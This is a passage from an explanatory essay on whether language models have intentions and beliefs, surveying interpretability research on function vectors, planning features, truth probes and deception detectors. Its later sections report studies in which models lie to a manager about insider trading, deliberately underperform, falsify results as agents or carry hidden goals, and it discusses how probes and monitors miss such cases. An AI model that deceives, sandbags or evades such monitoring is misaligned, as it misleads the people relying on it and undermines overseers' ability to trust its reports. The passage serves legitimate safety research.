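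All the open models in these studies are small by current standards, and in *Where's the Plan?* the rhyming word came on average only eight tokens after the line break. Newer models may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in larger models, as did Maar and colleagues, who also found stronger signs after instruction training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why basic training may do little to encourage planning. A model learning to predict existing text receives the correct next token whatever it predicted, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, such as a badly chosen "a". In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for text it has written itself, so it does have to continue from them.

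Some evidence comes from a more recent commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. As Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions of its activations indicated in advance that the line would end with "rabbit". Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that editing such descriptions changed the model's output in specific examples, but that the descriptions can also contain false claims.

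## Do the signals found so far behave like intentions?

Williams applied his five properties to two kinds of state inside language models. Output features, such as the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, make a model more likely to write particular text. Function vectors make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, he calls the results mixed. He thinks both kinds of state do fairly well on abstraction and reach in time, finds some evidence that they have a directive function, and thinks they do worst on commitment.

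### How to extract a task from a model

If a prompt lists the pairs rich–poor, young–old and big–small and ends with "up", a language model will usually continue with "down", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model's activity that encodes the task. They focused on attention heads, the parallel units of each layer's attention mechanism, because these move information between tokens.

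For each head, they averaged its output at the last token of many prompts that demonstrated the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "rich" might go with "small" and the examples no longer showed what to do. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured how much this helped:

effect of the head = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).

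GPT-J has 448 heads. The researchers kept the ten with the largest effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

The researchers added the vector to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J produced the answer the task required 5.5 per cent of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent, while adding the average of the whole activation raised it only to 9.5 per cent. These figures cover only items that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also increased the share of antonyms when the prompt called for a synonym. When GPT-J had to complete "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, adding the vector raised the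 share of antonyms from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent.

### Directing, reaching ahead and planning

Both candidates have a directive function on the minimal reading, since each helps to cause what it seems to represent. Williams adds that on the stricter reading, which depends on why a state exists, the case for a directive function is stronger in models trained on text they wrote themselves than in models that have only learned to predict existing text. Williams also notes that a model processes a whole prompt before it writes anything, so a function vector that is active halfway through the prompt directs no output and may just reflect what is happening in the text.

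The same doubt arises at the last token. The signal there could be a description, "This is a list of opposites", and a system that predicts text would write "down" if it represented the text that way. Todd and colleagues explain that a function vector triggers a procedure and does not perform the task directly. On Zina Ward's account, a trigger is a directive representation only if it can reach the same outcome in a different way when circumstances change, and these experiments did not test this by obstructing the model.

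Function vectors mostly affect the next word or two. One sometimes led GPT-J to translate a whole sentence into French, but the researchers added the vector again at every new token, so its effect did not have to persist. Output features can affect words further ahead without repeated intervention. The "rabbit" feature, for example, was active before Haiku began the line. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams's paper credits the two candidates with a reach of at least ten tokens. That distinguishes them from a prediction of the next word, but it is far shorter than the reach of an intention to retire in thirty years.

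Williams calls the evidence for planning fairly strong, mainly because of the couplet. Features for a rhyming sound activated "rabbit", which then influenced the words leading up to it. He compares this to how having an end leads a person to intend suitable means. The comparison fits the second step better than the first. Writing "like a" prepares for "rabbit" much as buying a ticket prepares for a trip to Rome, but "rabbit" is one way of rhyming, as going to Rome is one way of going abroad. Friedman and Duede, summarising his paper, are more cautious about planning because incompatible options do not fully exclude one another in the model. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results and the lack of subgoals are also reasons for caution.

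### One task, several vectors

Williams rates function vectors well for abstraction because a function vector for opposites doesn't specify which word the model will write, just as an intention to find a well-paid job doesn't specify the employer. But function vectors change with the format of the question, whereas a person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice.

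Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, including opposites and plurals, from four Llama and Qwen models. They used open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. To compare two vectors u and v, they computed the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

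which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations.

The researchers also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. When they ranked all heads by each method, the two top-20 lists had at most four heads in common.

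In one test, a prompt mixed pairs of opposites with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate the word. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added each vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
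| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but their effects were generally smaller. They also did very little when the prompt contained no examples, so they could strengthen a task already present in the prompt but not start one.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found a similar split between instructing a model and showing it examples. They extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and from examples of the same tasks. The 20 most important heads for each method had seven in common in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in models with 8 billion. The outputs of the shared heads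 became more alike in later layers, so the two methods may partly converge.

Orthogonal vectors can still have the same content, just as sentences in different languages can mean the same thing. The outputs in the table are stronger evidence that the content differs. The researchers inserted all the vectors into the same open-ended prompt, where a state that meant "give the opposite" should have produced "sweet" each time. The opening bracket in the table makes sense only as the start of a multiple-choice answer. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors do have abstract content, but of a more specific kind, such as "opposite, in multiple-choice format". An intention needs both the right content and control over behavior. The concept vectors come closer to the content a person's intention would have, but they have much less control over what the model does.

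### A rival word that stays active

When Haiku reached the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Williams treats this as evidence against commitment because the weaker candidate still influences the words that follow, whereas an intention should have settled which word would end the line. He also notes that the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs may end the line differently.

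The random draw is weak evidence against commitment, because developers can set the software to choose the most probable token every time. Every run would then end the same way, even though the model's weights would be the same.

The influence of the rival word is a more serious problem. Friedman and Duede's point about reserve plans is a reply to it. On this view, "habit" could be Haiku's plan B, much as a traveller who firmly intends to take the 9:10 may still buy a ticket that is also valid on the 9:40. They leave open whether this describes the model correctly, and argue that studying its representations in isolation cannot settle the question.

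A fallback should take over only if the first plan fails, and until then it should matter only when a choice would rule it out. A rival should influence the output towards its own outcome the whole time. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead, which fits both descriptions. The original line fits the fallback description less well, though one line is not much evidence. "Habit" cannot sensibly follow "His hunger was like a starving", so that wording did nothing to keep the ending available.

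Suppressing the weaker word would be more informative. Suppose a couplet ends with "rabbit" in 70 per cent of runs and "habit" in 30, and the model has so far written only words that suit both. If the two are still competing, suppressing "habit" should push the share of "rabbit" towards 100 per cent. If the model has already settled on "rabbit" in some runs, researchers should be able to identify those runs from the activations. Suppressing "habit" should make no difference in those runs unless researchers also block "rabbit".

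### Offering a better option midway

Commitment also requires some resistance to changing course, and an agent with a longer task would be easier to test for this than a poem. Suppose an agent has to copy files to one of two storage services that cost the same. It chooses service A. Before it has done any work that switching would waste, it receives a message that service B has cut its price. In other runs, the agent gets the same message before it chooses. The researchers vary the discount and compute

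resistance = discount at which half the runs switch to B after choosing A − discount at which half the runs choose B from the start.

If a discount of 1 per cent is enough to sway the agent before it chooses but 8 per cent is needed afterwards, the resistance is 7 percentage points. A resistance of zero would suggest that the agent just compares the prices again, unaffected by its earlier choice. If no discount could change that choice, the agent would be rigid rather than committed. The agent should also drop its choice if service A shuts down.

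To connect the resistance with a decoded signal, the researchers could remove the signal for A after the choice and check whether a small discount is then enough. They would also have to change any sentence where the agent wrote that it would use A, because rereading it could produce the resistance by itself.

Existing tests cover only parts of how intentions behave. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues. Suppose GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance, but changes its advice when it learns that one is on the way. The test then counts GPT-4 as having intended the user to call. This checks whether an aim ends once someone has achieved it, but an agent that abandoned its aims at the first distraction could also pass.

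In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B found its way across a grid to a goal. They report that distracting objects resembling the goal systematically influenced the model. They could decode only a rough map of the grid from its activations, and they attribute many of its apparent failures to errors in that map. The model may therefore have been wrong about where it was, rather than weakly committed to its goal.

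### Intentions to mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. On their view, a model's answers are strictly meaningless, and people read meaning into them as they might into a trail that an ant leaves in the sand.

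One argument for the link between meaning and intention uses the example of a woman who believes that an animal is stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that she means the cricket bat. What she said still seems false, which suggests that "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to.

The intentions they mean need not be conscious or sophisticated. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. They argue that language models lack even implicit intentions, because the software cuts text into tokens that may not be meaningful units and assigns "bat" the same vector in either sense. Training then teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. They say that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token.

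The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the first layer. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so the activation at "bat" will differ between a story about a cave and a story about cricket. The argument from training commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. If an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and output, the "rabbit" feature is at least a candidate.

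Even so, an intention to communicate requires more than that feature provides. A speaker wants a listener to understand something, but the experiments on function vectors and output features concern tasks and words, and they give no evidence that the model represents a reader. Williams, who holds that these states resemble intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that the model does not mean anything by what it writes, could therefore both be right.

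Other philosophers deny that meaning depends on the model's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the copier preserves the original, while a language model responds only to statistical patterns. If people had written the same texts in a language with English grammar but completely different meanings, training would have produced the same model. However, people talking about entirely different things would probably not write the same texts.

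A similar dispute concerns art. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that language models have no artistic intention because they produce text by sampling from probabilities. But the software samples only after the model's features have shaped those probabilities, so sampling alone does not show that the model lacks a plan. By contrast, Williams, Rajcic and colleagues argue in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions* that three kinds of intention that philosophers have considered necessary for authorship may all arise in at least some generative models. They conclude that if such models cannot be artists, a lack of intentions is unlikely to be the reason. The couplet gives limited support to the view that these intentions may arise, because choosing a word to end a line is much less than intending to make a poem.

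### Plans in writing

Plans in Bratman's sense can guide a person for months, while the output features in these experiments guided a model for about a line of verse. But AI agents can also write their plans down, for example in a file of notes that they reread as they work. *Agents and Philosophy* describes Bratman's plans as partial, hierarchical and extended in time, and a written plan can easily be all three. In the 1990s, Rao and Georgeff drew on Bratman to formalise a software architecture in which a program has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, with intentions being commitments to particular plans.

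Besides posing problems and filtering out incompatible options, intentions on Bratman's account lead an agent to track whether it is succeeding, according to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Suppose a coding agent writes the following plan:

1. Move the customer database to the new server.
2. Update the login page.
3. Shut down the old server.

The first step requires the agent to work out how to move the data. The third gives it a reason to reject a quick fix to the login page that relies on the old server. The agent tracks its progress by ticking off each step. Neither function vectors nor output features are known to play all three of these roles.

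However, a list can have this structure without controlling anything. Friedman and Duede point out that models' descriptions of what they are doing are often misleading, so a written plan might accompany an agent's actions without driving them. But when Cox and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with a misleading version, the models often changed their answers, so written text can influence what a model does next. For any particular agent, researchers could change a step in the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

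Following the altered plan would still not show commitment. An agent that did whatever the file contained would be treating its own plan like an order from someone else. If a researcher secretly added "delete the customer database" before the first step, an agent committed to moving the data should notice the conflict and either reject the new step or check it. The agent may also reconsider the whole plan every time it reads the file, even if the wording of the plan never changes. The storage test would work here too, with the choice of service A written in the agent's notes.

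The best candidate for an intention in Bratman's sense may therefore be the written plan together with the activations that carry it out. Davidson and colleagues showed that a written instruction can set up an internal state that makes a model perform a task, and a step in an agent's notes might work the same way. The notes would then preserve the plan over a long task, and short-lived activations would carry out each step. Researchers could test this by deleting a step before the agent reads it in some runs, and ablating the corresponding function vector after the agent reads it in others. Either change should stop the agent from carrying out that step without affecting the rest of its work.

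## Can a decoded signal show that a model means to deceive?

Suppose an AI travel agent tells a customer that a hotel is full when it has twenty free rooms. The agent may have misread the hotel's website, or it may be trying to get the customer to book somewhere else. It is deceiving the customer only in the second case. Deception combines a descriptive state, the belief that there are free rooms, with a directive one, the intention to make the customer believe otherwise. A probe that found only the belief would not show why the agent said something else. Finding only the aim of sending the customer elsewhere would not be enough either, because the agent might have that aim without knowing about the free rooms.

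### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model is like a belief. They assume researchers have a probe that reads the model's activations on a statement and labels the statement true or false.

The first standard is accuracy. The labels should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are meant to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is much harder to test whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given the text it learned from, though asking only for that might seem fairer.

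Coherence requires the probe's labels to be logically consistent. If it labels "Paris is in France" true, it should label "Paris is not in France" false, and it should give the same label to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same probe to work on statements about cities, numbers and job applicants. This standard is partly practical. A model could track the truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a new one.

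The last standard, use, is also one of Harding's conditions and requires the model to rely on the representation. Suppose a user asks what to take out in the rain, and researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is the hardest standard to test, because how a belief affects behavior depends on the system's goals. An honest travel agent and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing which hotels have rooms, but they tell the customer different things.

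Representations can meet each standard to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy or coherence is too weak a standard on its own, and the history of truth probes supports their argument.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences.

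Collin Burns and co-workers had tried to find beliefs through coherence, without telling the probe which statements were true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, set out the method. Let p⁺ be the probe's score for a statement and p⁻ its score for the opposite. Training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total of only 0.0025. But a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement could get the same scores. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that the method failed on negated sentences.

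Marks and Tegmark (2023) made a more careful attempt in *The Geometry of Truth*, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with opposites for many of them. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the larger models, probes labelled over 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly when trained only on comparisons between numbers.

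They also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63). Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some data sets of this kind, so the truth probes must have detected something else.

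To test whether the models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark asked them to label Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added the direction to the activations for false statements. On their scale, 0 means that the answer didn't change and 1 means that the model treated a false statement just like a true one. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they shifted true statements towards false instead. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests, although it was a poor guide to truth. True translations also tend to be the probable ones (the correlation was 0.95), so this experiment could not fully separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

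Lennart Bürger and co-workers explained the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They proposed that models represent truth along two directions, so that the activation for a statement is roughly

h = average for the topic + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks truth in general, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum t_G + t_P. For a true negated sentence, its score is

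(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is twice as strong as t_G, the score is negative and the probe labels the true sentence false. A classifier based on t_G avoids this problem. It was 94 per cent accurate on factual statements. According to slides for *Truth is Universal*, it was about as accurate at detecting a model's lies in 52 scenarios.

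The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, where Bürger's group had looked, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 got almost every negated sentence wrong. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences could have chosen one of these layers without noticing the problem.

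### True or commonly asserted

Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of. Nearly all of these truths are widely asserted, so a probe that detects "commonly asserted" will score as well as one that detects "true". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". The difference is crucial for detecting deception, because a model might repeat a common claim that it represents as false, or say something unpopular that it represents as true.

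Training on text rewards a model for tracking something close to truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the rest better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. But the advantage comes from tracking which statements appear together, so if careful writers all repeated the same error, grouping that error with the truths would improve prediction just as much.

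The texts a model was trained on can affect how statements score on a truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models, used versions of Qwen3-32B trained on texts that described different "worlds". The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating the claims of a model's own world lowered their scores, while negating those of the worlds it rejected raised them. This result would be expected whether the direction tracked the model's beliefs or what its training texts asserted.

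Statements that nobody has written down could help show whether a probe detects truth or only familiar phrases. Poulis and colleagues used equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". A probe trained on sums with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96, which is hard to explain if it detected only familiar phrases. With two or three operations, however, the probes did much worse. They also failed when a model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could answer these questions, so the probes may have failed because the models had no true beliefs about the answers to detect.

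There is also some evidence that models distinguish truth from past opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separated statements people of a past era believed from statements they already considered false. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. However, according to the paper, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

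In the widest test so far, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed relevant expertise. Ying and colleagues count these changed answers as lies because the model had answered differently when nobody stated an opinion. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, so in some cases the model may have changed its mind.

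A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. The model may not use it, though. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along various directions and measured how strongly it favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. Most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened this preference, while the general direction, which best met the standard of uniformity, weakened it. The effects were small, and the general direction may have mixed factual truth with agreeing with the user.

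### Belief and acceptance

A lawyer can treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Bratman calls this acceptance. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptance would also pass many tests for belief, because it guides what people do, applies to many subjects, and has to be fairly consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what people accept depends on their purposes and the stakes.

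Current truth probes cannot make this distinction because their training data doesn't contain it. The statements are labeled "true" or "false", but their purpose and stakes don't vary. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

Suppose an agent that plans deliveries reads, "For today's schedule, assume the bridge is closed," and the signal for "the bridge is closed" rises. A user then asks whether an ambulance could cross the bridge right now, which changes the purpose without adding any evidence about the bridge. If the agent had only accepted the closure for scheduling, that acceptance should stop guiding its answer. A belief that the bridge is closed should persist until the agent sees contrary evidence, such as traffic moving across it. A probe would have to predict both patterns before anyone could say which state it had found.

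Behaviour can provide some evidence too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini usually kept to this identity even under questioning, but not when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the first instruction seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen after that instruction.

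### Probes trained on deception

Researchers can train a probe directly on examples of deceptive and honest behaviour instead of looking for belief and intention separately. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers did this in 2025 with linear probes. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), they found that the probes performed strongly in several settings but warned that they were not yet robust.

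One of their test scenarios simulates a trading firm, where the model plays a trading program called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Other tests involve role-played lies and models that deliberately underperform.

Later work has made a single deception detector look less likely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer did. The best general-purpose probe improved the AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. These probes seem to detect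 several different properties that people group together as deception.

Some newer probes learn which tokens in a response to weight most, and others combine several layers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes one that reads the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that comparisons between probes and monitors that read only the text have had mixed results, and mentions that probes were ineffective in a test on a model with a hidden goal.

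Probes have also been useful on agents that use software tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for detecting when Gemini agents falsified something. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification when its alarm threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent.

In that experiment, the researchers had GLM-4.7-Flash process the text of Gemini's runs and trained the probe on GLM's activations. The probe must therefore have detected how GLM represented Gemini's behaviour rather than Gemini's own intention, much as a reader's brain might respond to a villain's lies. A probe can thus be useful for catching falsification without detecting an intention to deceive. Even when a probe is applied to the model that wrote the text, it could be detecting that model's recognition of deception rather than an intention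 to deceive.

### Why reliable examples are missing

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough such examples for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. The same false statement can come from strategic deception, a reflex or playing a part.

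An animal can mislead others without intending to. A stick insect misleads predators just by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have tricked its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs in order to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player, since nothing in that training requires it to represent what Alice believes.

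Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model means to deceive, because a false statement in a story isn't normally an attempt to deceive the person who asked for the story. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are secure after an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often suggested AI safety research.

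In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B for a single-letter answer to a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon. The model chose a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead the user, but it often went on to explain that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give one letter. They also allow that it may have been trying to deceive and doing it badly.

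Researchers could separate these explanations for the travel agent by changing what the customer knows. If the customer has just seen the hotel's list of free rooms, an agent following a strategy should drop the claim that the hotel is full or discourage the booking another way, while an agent with a fixed reflex should repeat the claim. If the agent is playing a part, telling it that the story is over should change what it says. One conversation rarely allows all these tests, and researchers would have to repeat them for every kind of example they wanted to label.

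The obvious alternatives have similar problems. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. These are usually easy to label, but a probe trained on them might detect only the written statement of intent. Or they could train a false belief into a model and watch it lie about that belief, but they would first have to check that the training had changed what the model believed.

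Agents may provide better evidence than chatbots, whose only actions are what they write. If the travel agent told one customer that the hotel was full and immediately booked a room there for another, it would be hard to argue that it had misread the website. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simpler examples work on strategic deception, but they do not claim that the detectors will fail.

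### One case in a thousand

Even with perfect labels, a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive cases and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest ones. If s is the share of deceptive cases it catches, f the share of honest cases that trigger it, and r the share of all cases that are deceptive, then

share of alarms that are right = s r / (s r + f (1 − r)).

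If 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 cases include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones. A probe that flags 99 per cent of deceptive cases and 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 99 cases correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. In a test where half the cases are deceptive, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from *AgentDecept*, again assuming 1 deceptive case in 1,000.

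| Detector | Correct alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical probe | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| *AgentDecept*, 2% false alarms | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, 1% false alarms | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The last two rows are probably too favourable, because the study counted false alarms per turn but detections per run. At the 2 per cent setting, if alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would trigger at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

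A high AUC can hide this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms. The truth direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUC of 0.96 on new statements, but it caught only half of the positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

An alarm from the hypothetical probe is still informative, since it raises the chance of deception from 0.1 to 9 per cent. An alarm from a second check with the same error rates would raise it to about 91 per cent if the two checks made mistakes independently. Two probes on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so examining what the agent did would be a better second check. However, nobody knows how common strategic deception is, and nobody can measure s for it without labelled examples.

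### How developers describe these findings

Developers often use cautious words when they publish work on models' inner states. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability team summarises an October 2025 paper as finding "evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states". In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat its preliminary results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

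Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that Gemma "wanted" to refuse, putting the verb in quotation marks. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They are comfortable saying that Gemini thinks a programmer is using one piece of software when he is using another, because that description tells the programmer what to add to the prompt. They are much less willing to say that a model intends to deceive, because researchers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

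## Whose intention would it be?

The probe that detected Gemini's falsifications read the activations of another model, GLM, which had falsified nothing. An intention decoded from a model's activations may also belong to the user, to the author of a text the model is continuing, or to a character in that text. Even when these are ruled out, it is unclear what "the model itself" refers to.

### Representing an intention without having it

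*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models represent what a user is trying to achieve with a message. In each message, the sender presented something they had made, hoping for either admiration or criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, such as "here it is: the birdhouse", and only the words before them revealed what the sender wanted. Kwon phrased each wish in eight ways and tested a probe on phrasings it had not been trained on.

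In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time at the best layer, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Five other models gave the same result. Some senders only hinted at their wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or would go into a portfolio. Probes still identified the wish with 87 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for the word-frequency classifier.

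The user, not Qwen, wanted admiration for the birdhouse, and the models often failed to act on that kind of wish. When senders wanted admiration, three of the six models offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43 per cent of their replies. Steering reduced this to between 2 and 15 per cent, though only along a direction that Kwon had to search for and describes as closely tied to the representation. Even a model that responds with admiration has acted on the user's wish without making it its own.

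Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a general reason to expect such representations. People write to achieve things, so predicting their text well requires inferring what they believe and want. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the model's text much as an author's own states influence what the author writes.

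He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without telling it who had written them. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. If each proposition is one token and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, that is about the best any reader could do. An author who believes everything will draw the first five propositions from the same set in 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16 of articles, and a reader will then guess wrong. Since a third of the authors are of this type, the lowest possible error rate is 1/3 × 1/16, or about 2 per cent.

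When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for authors of type A, its output fitted that type 89 per cent of the time. Yet he denies that the network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. It can only be made to act like one author or another.

Successful steering does not show whose intention a signal represents. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line of verse leading up to the word "rabbit", it may have been planning the line, or representing the plan of a poet who would write such a line. But no such poet exists, and if the representation does everything a plan would do, it differs from a plan only in not belonging to anyone.

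### Role-play and the Assistant

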